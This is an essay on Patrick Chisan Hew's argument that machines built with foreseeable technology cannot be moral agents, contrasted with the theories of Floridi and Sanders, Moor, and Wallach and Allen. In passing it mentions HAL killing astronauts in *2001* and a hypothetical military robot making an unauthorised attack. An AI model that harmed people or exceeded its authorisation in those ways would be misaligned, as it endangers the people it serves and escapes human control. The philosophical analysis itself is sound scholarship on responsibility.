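# Patrick Chisan Hew and rival theories of artificial moral agency

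## Hew's argument, from the mousetrap to learning machines

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is a being that others can rightly praise or blame for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Andrew Eshleman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001), contrasts this with a looser use of "responsible", in which a wet spring may be responsible for thick vegetation without deserving credit for it. An artificial moral agent is a machine that counts as a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to qualify, and some use the term in senses that don't involve praise or blame.

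The question matters in practice because it can be hard to find the person to blame when a computer helps cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, weak testing, a bad interface and overconfidence all played a part, and analysts found it hard to blame any one person. Machines that learn make this harder still, since their makers may not be able to predict what they will do. In the 2000s Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, James Moor, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen all described forms of moral agency that a machine could have. Most philosophers still deny that current computers are moral agents in the sense of being morally responsible.

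Patrick Chisan Hew tried to strengthen the case for that denial in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2014. Hew worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's biography, *Patrick Hew*, he joined the Department of Defence in 2000 with a doctorate in mathematics and intelligent information processing systems, and has since analysed subjects including submarine operations, missile defence and electronic warfare. He concluded that, with foreseeable technologies, an artificial agent carries no responsibility for its behaviour and humans keep all of it.

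### What Hew means by a moral agent

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe the debate about whether machines can be moral agents as a search for necessary and sufficient conditions. A thing must meet every necessary condition to qualify, while meeting a sufficient condition is enough by itself. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the battery may be flat.

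Hew looks only for a necessary condition for moral agency. He thinks that working out what suffices for moral praise is perhaps *the* question of moral philosophy, and he does not try to answer it. His test can therefore rule out moral agency in a machine but cannot confirm it, since a machine that passes might still lack something else that moral agency requires.

Hew defines an agent as something that can act in the world. An agent is praiseworthy, and so a moral agent, if it deserves praise for having performed an action, where "praise" also covers blame. He takes this from what he calls the standard view of moral agency, following the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma. He considers the standard view a sensible place to start, but doesn't claim that it is correct.

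The standard view, as Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, sets it out, asks for two capacities, which are each necessary and together sufficient:

- The agent can choose its acts freely. At the very least it must be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B helplessly angry, B has not freely chosen what B then does.
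- The agent knows right from wrong. It has to understand moral concepts, grasp basic moral principles, notice which facts make a rule relevant and apply the rule correctly in plain cases.

Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities presuppose consciousness, and Behdadi and Munthe include consciousness in the standard view. Hew makes neither claim; he agrees with critics that consciousness is hard to assess, and proposes first checking whether an outside human is the source of everything the machine does. If a machine turned out to drive its own behaviour, further thresholds might apply. So his argument concerns the first capacity, not a machine's grasp of right and wrong.

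The idea that praise depends on an action's origin goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he reserves praise and blame for voluntary actions. He calls an action compulsory when its "moving principle is outside" and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind or captors carry someone off. Hew equates this moving principle with the rules that a system follows. (He cites the passages to three different chapters of Book III, but they are all in the first chapter of the W. D. Ross translation he uses.) Hew does not use the other half of Aristotle's account, which excuses people who act out of ignorance.

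The match with Aristotle is close but not exact. Aristotle applies "voluntary" to the moment of action. A man who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily because the principle that moves his limbs is in him, even though no one would choose to do it in the abstract. Hew looks further back and asks where the rules came from.

Hew uses the easily misread term "intelligent agent" as computer scientists do, to mean anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors without human intervention. Even thermostats, cruise controls and the valve that refills a toilet tank qualify. Engineers call such devices autonomous, meaning only that no human has to step in, whereas moral philosophers, especially those who follow Kant, reserve the word for a being that can impose the moral law on itself. Hew thinks this shared vocabulary has caused a lot of confusion, and his argument amounts to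 an account of why being autonomous in the engineer's sense doesn't make a machine autonomous in the philosopher's.

### The mousetrap and the criterion

Hew begins with a mousetrap, an intelligent agent of the simplest type. It follows two rules: monitor the pressure on the trigger, and activate the trap if the pressure exceeds a threshold. Nobody thinks that a mousetrap deserves praise for catching a mouse or blame for catching a finger. Hew argues that the trap acts entirely at the volition of the humans who designed, built, placed and armed it, so they hold all the responsibility. Anyone who disagrees has to accept that every intelligent agent, even a toilet valve, could be praiseworthy.

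Another way to put this is that humans supplied all the rules the mousetrap follows. That version generalises:

1. Take any system S and list whatever supplied it with its rules. Each of these is a supplier, S′.
2. List the suppliers of each S′, which are the S″, then the suppliers of those, and so on.
3. Read off every chain S, S′, S″, … that results. A system with several suppliers has several chains.
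4. If every chain arrives, after finitely many steps, at a human (or several humans) outside all the systems that come before in the chain, then S is not a moral agent.

Hew writes S⁽ⁿ⁾ for S with n primes. The condition in the last step is then that each chain has some finite n for which S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is an external human. When a human designs the mousetrap, n is 0 because the first supplier is human. If the trap instead comes from an assembly machine that an engineer programmed, the chain runs from the trap to the machine to the engineer, and n is 1. Hew's shorthand is that a praiseworthy agent's rules, *and the mechanisms for supplying those rules*, must not come entirely from external humans. The part about rules covers the case where n is 0, and the part about mechanisms covers larger n.

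The criterion applies to S only if every chain reaches a human outside the system. The human must be outside because a human can also be a working part of a system. Hew imagines a person who lies in wait to ambush a mouse. This person closes a loop from sensors to effectors just as the trap does, but acts on their own volition and may well deserve the credit. They may not deserve it if someone else coerced them.

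Denying that the machine is a moral agent doesn't settle who is responsible for what it did, so Hew adds a separate procedure that assigns responsibility for S to the humans at the ends of the chains when the criterion rules out S. He presents this as an implication of the criterion, but it looks more like a second claim, because a reader could accept the criterion and still think that nobody is responsible for a harm that nobody could foresee. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". Hew replies that the people who chose to build or use an unpredictable machine take on responsibility for the consequences.

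Hew sets aside the question of how to divide responsibility among those people. If a military robot makes an unauthorised attack, for instance, the programmer and the commanding officer may each bear some of the blame, depending on how much the attack resulted from a fault in the machine and how much from misuse, but the robot bears none. Civil aviation already treats it as an axiom that the human operator is ultimately responsible for automation, and Hew sees himself as replacing that axiom with an argument.

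### Which machines the criterion catches

A mousetrap never changes its rules, so it plainly fails the criterion. Machines that do change their rules are harder cases, and Hew examines seven technologies that might seem to meet it.

Machine learning shows the pattern most clearly. A learning system has a program, S, that turns inputs into outputs, and a second program, S′, that changes S in the light of experience. S may change in ways its makers never expected, but S′ stays as a human programmer wrote it. The chain runs from S to S′ and ends at the programmer, with n equal to 1. Hew agrees with Matthias that a learning machine's rules can change while it operates, but replies that the rules by which it learns do not.

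The same thing happens with self-modifying code, which rewrites itself as it runs. In the examples Hew knew of, the section that does the rewriting stayed fixed. Evolutionary computing grows a population of candidate solutions over many rounds and culls the weaker ones. Nobody writes the winning solution, but a programmer sets the rules for how candidates grow and which survive.

Some adaptive systems can assess and revise their own way of adapting, so that the logic of adaptation itself evolves. In the systems Hew cites, though, a fixed human-written program governs how that logic evolves. The extra layer lengthens the chain, but the chain still ends in a program that people wrote.

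The other three technologies are easier to address. Programs that print exact copies of themselves are already a textbook exercise, and human programmers wrote them. The label "self-organising" is ambiguous. Some engineers apply it to a computer that configures its own driver when the user plugs in a new device, but the operating system picks the driver using an algorithm that somebody wrote. Hypercomputation is the study of computing functions that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could compute. This extra computing power would make no difference, since a programmer would still supply the rules.

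Hew applies the same reasoning to machines built to behave ethically. Thomas Powers had explored a computer that would generate its own moral maxims and test them for consistency, roughly as Kant recommends. Such a machine would need rules for accepting each new maxim, and a programmer would supply them. Hew thinks this holds however well the machine performs, and that it is a mistake to assume a system will begin to supply its own rules just by becoming more sophisticated.

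This is a survey of what engineers had built or could foresee by 2014, not a proof about all possible machines, and Hew words it that way, with phrases like "in examples to date" and "in current implementations". A single system with no fixed, human-written part at the top would contradict the survey's conclusion, but it would not refute his criterion.

Hew says his closest precedent is *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008), which imagines an artificial agent that runs on a table of instructions. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that an agent that cannot modify the table is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility, and that the designer retains strong responsibility even if the agent can modify the whole table. Hew adds that, with foreseeable technology, no agent could modify its whole table, because the part that does the modifying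 stays intact. The machine can therefore be divided into a fixed part, S′, that rewrites a changeable part, S, and the criterion applies to it as it does to any other learning system.

### The loop

Hew describes only one way out in any detail. Suppose S′ supplies the rules of S, and S supplies the rules of S′. Tracing the suppliers back from S gives S, S′, S, S′ and so on for ever, without reaching an outside human. The loop can also close further along the chain, where some S⁽ⁿ⁾ takes its rules from a system nearer the start. In every version, a system that rewrites something below it ends up rewriting itself.

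Hew claims that this is beyond foreseeable technology, not that it is impossible, and that speculating about whether such a thing is plausible is different from showing that it exists. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing. In a February 1947 lecture, quoted in Tech Monitor's *Tech Time Machine*, he imagined a machine whose instruction tables might modify themselves "if good reason arose".

Hew is rather imprecise about how much would have to change. Read literally, his criterion requires only one endless chain, even if other chains lead directly back to the original programmer. But when he tells ethicists what to look out for, he describes systems whose modifications *erase* the rules and mechanisms that humans first supplied, which requires much more than closing a loop.

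He does see neural networks as one possible route. These consist of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and each unit's state depends on inputs from other units. If the states of some units could define the rules that other units use, the network as a whole might supply its own rules. Hew then withdraws most of this suggestion, because if training by humans determines the states and weights, an external human has supplied the rules and the network no longer qualifies. He leaves unclear how much of the training humans would have to control for this to apply.

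### Two questions from reviewers

Hew argues that the criterion does not rule out an adult human in her "right mind", a case raised by a reviewer, even though parents and teachers gave her many of her rules. If we describe her as a system that follows rules, Hew replies, we should count her among the suppliers of those rules. One of her chains is then S, S, S, …, the shortest possible loop. Her parents may stand at the end of other chains, but the criterion rules out a system only if every chain ends in an outside human, and this one never does. The criterion does not establish that she *is* a moral agent, and Hew wanted only to show that it doesn't rule her out.

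He proposes that she is among her own suppliers but doesn't explain how she becomes one. Aristotle offers a partial explanation in a later chapter of the same book. He argues that people form their characters by what they repeatedly do, much as athletes do by training, and so are partly responsible for who they become.

The second question was about a human who builds a machine, which builds a more sophisticated machine, and so on through a huge but finite number of generations. Is the human still responsible for what the last machine does, or does moral responsibility "dwindle away"?

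Hew first considers a case where everyone knows what the final product will be, again a mousetrap. A mousetrap is not praiseworthy, and the humans behind it hold all the responsibility for it. He then supposes that the same mousetrap is the product of a thousand generations of machines, which should make it no more praiseworthy. The machines in between can be very simple, each assembling the next from parts by a fixed algorithm, so they aren't praiseworthy either. If human responsibility decreased with each generation, enough generations would let the humans escape some or all of the responsibility for an ordinary mousetrap, which contradicts the starting point. Hew concludes that no number of generations can serve as the threshold. His reasoning assumes that whatever responsibility the machines lack must belong to the humans, which comes more from his procedure for ascribing responsibility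 than from the mousetrap example.

Hew also imagines a builder machine whose output nobody can predict. Since we chose to switch it on, it seems reasonable that we are fully responsible for whatever it builds. Later we discover that the builder was the first of a long line of machines, each of which built the next out of our sight. If responsibility dwindles over generations, we have now lost some of ours, although only our knowledge of the intermediate steps has changed. Hew admits that this is not an outright contradiction, but he calls it unsatisfactory. That seems fair, because it would be odd if people could shed blame by looking more closely at how their machine works.

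The reviewer had also said that the machines grow more sophisticated, which leads Hew to a case where he makes a concession. In this case, the first machine eventually builds another that modifies the first, until the first machine's rules bear no resemblance to those the human supplied. Hew's criterion does not rule out whatever the two machines go on to build. He says that responsibility has gone into an infinite loop rather than dwindled. His procedure then cannot be used to identify who is responsible, because it covers only the systems that the criterion rules out.

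## Floridi and Sanders on a machine that learns noughts and crosses

Ten years before Hew's paper, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and called their subject "mind-less morality". Hew discusses their proposal briefly and says he finds its criteria difficult to work with. The criteria are easier to follow when applied to a single simple machine.

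### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think we can't say whether something is an agent until we have said which of its features we are observing. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of such features, each with a defined range of possible values. Suppose we overhear three people discussing an object. A collector says it has had only one owner, a hobby mechanic says the engine isn't the original, and an economist says spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it at a different level. A level that includes all the features of another and adds more is lower, or more concrete, than the other.

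At any given level, a thing that changes has states, plus "transition rules" that take it from one state to another. Floridi and Sanders count it as an agent if it has three properties:

- **Interactivity.** It and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its state without an outside stimulus. (This is a third meaning for a word that engineers and Kantians already use differently.)
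- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the transition rules themselves, so that it appears to learn from experience.

Hew requires less than this of an "intelligent agent". A thermostat that only reads the temperature and switches a heater is an intelligent agent for Hew, but it has only the first of these properties. A mousetrap also has only the first.

Under a further rule, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of a morally qualifiable action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with two agents, H and W, seen through a hospital's security camera. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the temperature of the room and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. Under the rule, both are moral agents. One is a human and the other is a machine, but we aren't told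 which and can't tell from the footage. Floridi and Sanders conclude that anyone who can't tell them apart should accept that some machines are moral agents.

They also say that neither H nor W was simply following predetermined instructions. Hew would say that the machine was, but to say so he needs information that the camera doesn't record. So the dispute depends partly on which level of abstraction we should use.

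### Menace at three levels

Floridi and Sanders's most detailed example is Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the AI researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and wrote about in 1961. Menace plays O and goes first, so it makes at most five moves in a game. It has a matchbox for each of the some 300 positions in which it might have to move, with symmetrical positions counted as one. Each box holds beads of different colours, one colour for each legal move. On Menace's turn, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the move its colour stands for.

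The operator then updates every box that Menace used:

- After a loss, the operator removes the bead that was drawn.
- After a draw, the operator puts it back with one more of the same colour.
- After a win, the operator puts it back with three more.

Suppose a box holds four green beads and four red ones, and Menace picks green. The chance of picking green from that box next time changes from 50% to 3/7 (about 43%) after a loss, 5/9 (56%) after a draw or 7/11 (64%) after a win. Over enough games, the losing moves disappear and Menace stops losing.

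Floridi and Sanders describe Menace at three levels:

| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | The board after each move, and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | A long series of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole system | The games, the boxes, the beads and the manual | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who watches a single game can't see whether Menace's way of playing ever changes. Over a tournament its results improve, and ordinary statistics would show that its rule for choosing moves is changing, so at this level it is an agent. When we open the boxes, it stops being one, because we see that it always follows the same rule of drawing a bead at random and updating the boxes as the manual instructs. The beads are part of Menace's state, so learning changes its state but not its rules.

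This last verdict is open to doubt, because Floridi and Sanders also say that if a system stores its transition rules in its internal state, and we can observe that state, then adaptability may follow from the other two properties. That seems to describe Menace with its boxes open, since the beads set the odds of every move. Whether Menace is adaptive at the lowest level therefore depends on whether we count the beads as part of its state or its rules, and it isn't obvious why we have to count them as state.

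Hew's criterion, which rules out any system whose chains of suppliers all end in outside humans, gives a clearer answer. Let S be the boxes and beads that select the moves. The procedure for adding and removing beads is S′, and Michie, who wrote it, is S″, so n is 1. Michie also chose the beads that were in the boxes at the start, which gives a second chain with n equal to 0. Menace's opponent is arguably a supplier too, because the opponent's play affects which beads survive, but the opponent is another outside human or a program that somebody wrote. Every chain ends in an outside human, so Menace isn't a moral agent. (The matchbox version needs a person to move the beads, which puts a human inside the system. A computer version avoids this complication.)

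When we open the boxes, we see Hew's division between a changeable S and a fixed S′. Floridi and Sanders deny that Menace is an agent at the level of the whole system, because a fixed rule governs all of its learning. Menace fails Hew's criterion for the same reason. Hew calls their framework "effectively a mirror image" of his own way of talking. Where they say that something is an agent at one level but not at another, he would say that it is one type of agent but not another.

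However, Hew would still call a computerised Menace an intelligent agent, while Floridi and Sanders don't consider it an agent at all at the third level. The two approaches could also disagree about humans. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether scientists could one day model a person as an automaton with known states and fixed rules. If scientists could, she wouldn't be adaptive at a low enough level either, but Hew's criterion still wouldn't rule her out, because he counts her among her own suppliers.

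### Which level should decide?

Floridi and Sanders prefer a level like the tournament for a practical reason. Users of early software could read the code and see the program's whole state, so the lowest level suited them. Most users today can't see the code they run, so a level that hides it is more appropriate. Floridi and Sanders add that the moral accountability of artificial agents only became a critical issue once people were downloading programs they couldn't inspect.

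Hew's thought experiment about a disguised builder machine counts against this. If learning how a machine works doesn't change how responsible we are for what it does, then responsibility can't depend on what users see. On Floridi and Sanders' account, Menace is an agent to a player who knows only its results, but stops being one if she opens the boxes, although nothing about Menace has changed. This seems a good reason not to base praise or blame on the user's view. The objection is weaker against Floridi and Sanders than it might be, because they don't think that being a moral agent makes a machine responsible.

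Grodzinsky and colleagues reply to Floridi and Sanders by distinguishing the user's view from the designer's. (They label these LoA1 and LoA2, but Floridi and Sanders use the same labels differently, and their LoA2 is the level at which H and W look alike.) A designer can see whether the table of instructions that controls an agent is modifiable. An unmodifiable table distinguishes the machine from a human, even if the two seem alike to a user. On this view, H and W are hard to tell apart only because we are watching them through a camera, and the company that built the machine could easily tell which was which.

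Floridi partly answers this by saying that, although agency is relative to a level, not just any level will do. We can rank levels by how well their models serve our purposes, for instance by how informative the models are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. This seems right, but it favours Hew on his question. The user's level may be enough for someone who wants to know how an email filter will treat her messages, but someone who wants to know who could have prevented a harm will learn more from the designer's level, which shows what people wrote and could have written differently.

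In 2008 Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller raised another objection, which Hew supports. They argued that Floridi and Sanders would need a level of abstraction that specifies what being moral is in order to show that computers can be autonomous moral agents. Floridi and Sanders do offer something like this, which they call a threshold. They combine the observable features into a single value, and an agent is morally good if that value stays within an agreed tolerance. For an email filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For an advanced hospital thermostat that regulates its own criteria, it could be the gap between patients' actual and desired well-being.

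Even Menace can have a threshold. Suppose a company uses it as the opponent in a commercial game. Let T(M) be the number of games after which a system starting in state M never loses again, and let T₀(M) be the most the company will accept, since a game that is too easy to win might not sell. Menace then behaves ethically if T(M) ≤ T₀(M). I think this strange use of "ethically" counts in favour of Johnson and Miller.

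The formula shows whether an agent stays within the tolerance, but Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The standard of morality therefore comes from outside the level of abstraction.

### Accountable but not to blame

Floridi and Sanders agree with Hew that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine. They think it can still be a moral agent, because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil effect if it is the source of that effect. It is responsible, meaning that it deserves praise or blame, only if it also has the right intentional states. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable but not responsible, if it has the three properties of an agent.

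Their examples come from outside computing. Search-and-rescue dogs help to save lives, and people are grateful to them, but for the dogs it is a game. We can identify a dog as the source of something good without thinking it deserves moral credit. Oedipus did his best to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both. Floridi and Sanders hold that he is accountable for these evils but not responsible for them, so their distinction applies to adult humans as well as machines.

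In practice, holding a machine accountable means monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders say this is no more a punishment than building higher banks along a river that floods. But we can build up a river's banks without regarding the river as a moral agent, so it is unclear why repairing a machine requires regarding it as one.

Much of the dispute with Hew is therefore about what "moral agent" means. A learning machine that harms a patient can be a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because it is a source of evil, but not in Hew's, because it isn't praiseworthy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility don't arise.

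### Is some human always fully responsible?

There is also a disagreement that better definitions wouldn't remove. Hew holds that humans keep all the responsibility for what a machine does. Floridi and Sanders think that the search for an accountable human can fail, and they give a long list of reasons:

- Teams write most software, and managers' decisions, specifications and testing may matter as much as the programming.
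- Developers use ready-made components whose origin and quality may be uncertain, and other people maintain the software for years afterwards.
- Programs can interact in ways that nobody can foresee.
- Some software is probabilistic or adaptive, and some is itself the output of another program.

Floridi and Sanders conclude that it is outdated to think we can always find an accountable human. In their scheme nobody can be responsible without being accountable, so when no human is accountable, no human is responsible either. They count being able to "stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual" as an advantage of their view. Hew's chain of suppliers is a method for carrying out that regress.

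Hew can accept most of the list. If a team wrote the software, the chains lead back to several humans. If a program wrote it, the chain is longer. The people behind components of uncertain origin are hard to find, but they still exist. The difficult cases for Hew are those where we can find everyone involved but none of them could have foreseen the harm.

Matthias had cases like these in mind when he described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Hew presents Matthias's argument in three parts. First, modern machines are to some degree unpredictable, yet we need them for tasks that simpler means can't handle. Second, manufacturers understand their machines less and less as more sophisticated methods replace handwritten programs. Third, learning machines can change the rules they act on while they operate. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the humans responsible in such cases, and that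 holding the machine responsible would challenge our traditional ways of assigning responsibility.

Hew replies that responsibility falls on those who choose to build or use the machine, but this depends on who makes that choice. Matthias suggests that society as a whole chooses to use a risky technology. Hew answers that individuals make the choice, even if some choose to follow others, and that if someone was coerced, the responsibility belongs to whoever coerced them.

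This is convincing when people are reckless, as when a hospital installs an untested learning system, but less convincing when they took every reasonable precaution. We can fairly ask them to justify the risk they chose to take, but they don't necessarily deserve as much blame for a death that nobody could have predicted as for one they expected. Hew's wording is more cautious at this point than in his conclusion. He says he would assign "some of the responsibility" to those who build or use the machine.

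To get from "none for the machine" to "all for humans", Hew also needs the premise that every harm a machine causes carries full responsibility, which somebody must hold. This isn't true of harms in general. When lightning starts a fire, the lightning isn't responsible, and often nobody else is either. If Floridi and Sanders are right about Oedipus, there can be nobody to blame even when a harm has a human source. The mousetrap doesn't establish the premise, because the people who set a mousetrap know what it will do.

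One could defend the premise as a policy by arguing that builders will be more careful if they have to answer for everything their machines do. That may be a good reason to make them pay compensation, but Hew defines responsibility as deserving praise or blame, and a policy can be useful without anyone deserving blame. His claim that the machine bears no responsibility doesn't rely on this premise.

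*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns of "ethics sinks", where people mistakenly treat something as a moral agent and so fail to notice a responsibility gap. Floridi and Sanders don't make this mistake, but readers who miss their distinction between accountability and responsibility easily could.

### Floridi's view in 2026

Floridi still thinks machines can act without minds. He develops the idea in *La differenza fondamentale* (2025), which appeared in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026). In a September 2026 interview, ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, he calls AI "Agency without Intelligence" and says that his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot. He presents this as a continuation of his earlier work. In a reply to a critic, published with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*,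 he cites the 2004 paper when he describes AI as a new form of agency.

Floridi now sounds much closer to Hew on responsibility. He told ISSNAF that it stays with the people who "designed, bought, and deployed" a system, even when it is hard to say which of them is responsible. He and Sanders had treated that difficulty as a reason to stop insisting that a human be responsible. He now treats it as a practical problem that doesn't affect where responsibility lies. How much his view has changed depends on how one reads the earlier work, which also said that the creators of artificial agents have a special responsibility. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* reads the 2004 model as already leaving humans in charge of machines that can't take responsibility themselves.

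Floridi's new position has the same weakness as Hew's, since a machine's inability to answer for a harm doesn't guarantee that some person deserves the blame. Floridi excludes the machine from responsibility because it doesn't understand what it is doing, while Hew excludes it because humans supplied its rules. A machine that had replaced all its original rules but understood nothing would still bear no responsibility on Floridi's view, but Hew's criterion would not exclude it.

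## Moor, Wallach and Allen on machines that weigh ethical considerations

On the standard view, a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Hew's argument is about free choice. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, was more interested in how much a machine could learn about right and wrong, and whether it could act on what it had learned. Wendell Wallach of Yale and the philosopher Colin Allen asked similar questions with engineers in mind.

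Hew hardly discusses Moor. He mentions a "parallel discussion" about artificial ethical agents and says his findings may apply where the two concepts overlap. Anyone comparing Hew with Moor has to infer Hew's position by applying his criterion to Moor's examples.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor sorts agents into four kinds. He kept the scheme in a later version of the article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

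| Kind | What it takes | Moor's example | Hew's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner to be on time | Rules it out, because people designed the watch |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes ethical considerations, usually safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Rules it out, because people chose the checks it makes |
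| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information and works out what to do in varied situations | A disaster-relief robot that decides whom to help first | Rules it out if people wrote its principles or the program by which it learns them |
| Full ethical agent | It is an explicit ethical agent that also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | Doesn't rule her out, because she is among her own suppliers |

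(Intentionality means having mental states that are about something, such as a belief about the weather.)

Moor uses the word "ethical" without implying praise, and he also describes unethical agents, such as a computer that sends spam because a virus has infected it. An agent can belong to more than one kind, and he admits that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

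Moor thinks robot ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents. His disaster-relief example comes from Hurricane Katrina, where he considered the human relief effort incompetent. A robot that could track large amounts of information might distribute help more fairly, and might at some point have to make triage decisions. To judge its competence, we could compare its decisions with people's or ask it to justify them. Moor prefers the second test because people often disagree about the right decision. He adds that we shouldn't hand some decisions to a robot even if it is competent to make them, such as what someone will have for her next meal.

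Moor claims that an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it. Kant made a similar distinction using the example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. A cash machine pays out the right amount, as an honest person would, but considerations of honesty play no part in how it works.

It isn't clear how much a machine must do to count as an explicit ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, imagine a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, on the principle that it should maximise happiness. They classify it as a very simple explicit ethical agent. But if the programmers renamed "happiness" to "score", the car would drive exactly the same way. The car falls short of Moor's description of explicit agents, which can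 resolve conflicts between principles in a way that fits the facts.

### Chess, free will and repair

Moor expects people to object that a machine without consciousness can't really do ethics. He replies that a chess computer plays chess without being conscious. It only has to receive the information it needs and process it well enough to make reasonable moves.

Moor gives a similar answer about free will. People often think that acting ethically requires free will because humans have to overcome temptation and self-interest. He asks why engineers couldn't build a robot without those weaknesses, so that it was "more like angels than us". He also notes that nobody says a program can't play championship chess because it lacks free will.

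The comparison with chess works for judging how good the robot's decisions are. But people also care about free will because it seems to affect whether someone deserves praise, and the comparison doesn't help with that, since a program can win a game without deserving any credit.

Moor deals with responsibility separately. He says robots that aren't full ethical agents wouldn't have rights, so we could hold them causally responsible for what they did and then repair them. This is close to what Floridi and Sanders call accountability. Hew has no reason to object, since causal responsibility applies even to a mousetrap that bruises a finger.

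Moor also says that robots are unlikely to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, "if at all". Hew makes much the same forecast about moral agents, but for a different reason. Moor's full agents need consciousness, intentionality and free will, while Hew asks only whether a machine could help supply its own rules.

### Wallach and Allen's scale

In *Moral machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen argue that full moral agency for machines is a long way off, but that engineers need to start building "functional morality" now. They place machines along two dimensions, autonomy (independence from direct human oversight) and sensitivity to ethical values.

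Operational morality is at the bottom. The designers can predict every situation the machine will meet, and they build in suitable responses. Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, says functional morality becomes necessary once the designers can no longer predict how the machine will behave with new inputs. The machine then has to process moral considerations when it chooses what to do. Full moral agency is at the far end of both dimensions.

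An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little sensitivity to values. MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on medical ethics, is the opposite. Wallach and Allen count both as examples of functional morality, but in Moor's scheme an autopilot is only an implicit ethical agent, because its designers built safety into it and it doesn't reason about ethics. Moor's label seems to fit better, because an autopilot responds to changes in altitude and wind without weighing moral considerations, even if passengers' lives depend on its responses.

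Wallach and Allen describe three ways to build a more sensitive machine:

- **Top-down.** Engineers program in an ethical theory or a set of rules. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, points out that even a simple utilitarian calculation would require extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of actions.
- **Bottom-up.** The machine learns from experience, for instance by trying out actions and receiving rewards for good ones. In 2009 Wallach thought that learning algorithms were still far from matching very young children.
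- **Hybrid.** The machine combines rules with learning. Wallach and Allen consider this the most promising approach.

Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought it gave up on top-down designs too quickly. Two researchers had already programmed a version of the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a side effect differently from harm as a means, and their program could give understandable reasons for its choices.

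Hew thinks the choice of design makes no difference, because programmers supply either the rules of a top-down machine or the learning procedure of a bottom-up one. Wallach partly agrees, saying that the values programmed into robots are largely those of the designers or the companies they work for.

Wallach and Allen disagree with Hew about what separates today's machines from full moral agency. They place it further along the same two dimensions as an autopilot, independence and sensitivity to values. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, reads them as taking gradual progress towards it seriously, even if engineers never get all the way. On Hew's account, a machine could advance far on both dimensions and still be no closer to deserving praise, because neither change affects who supplied its rules.

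Danielson suggests a position between the two. We already have moral relations with "lesser moral agents" such as dogs, which we can trust to follow some rules while their owners stay responsible. Hew could accept that description of a robot if it left out the words "moral agent".

### The Moral Turing Test

None of these philosophers praised or blamed the machines of their day. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit say a machine that unknowingly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire. They put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, and aim only for machines that "act as if they were moral agents". So the argument with Hew is largely about whether competent moral judgement is enough to call a machine an "agent".

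In a 2000 paper, Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had set a higher goal, saying that the ultimate objective should be "to build a morally praiseworthy agent", which is what Hew means by a moral agent. They also proposed a Moral Turing Test. Alan Turing's original version tests whether a judge who exchanges written messages with a machine can tell it from a person. In the moral version, as Hew describes it, a robot may count as a moral agent if its behaviour is functionally indistinguishable from a moral person's.

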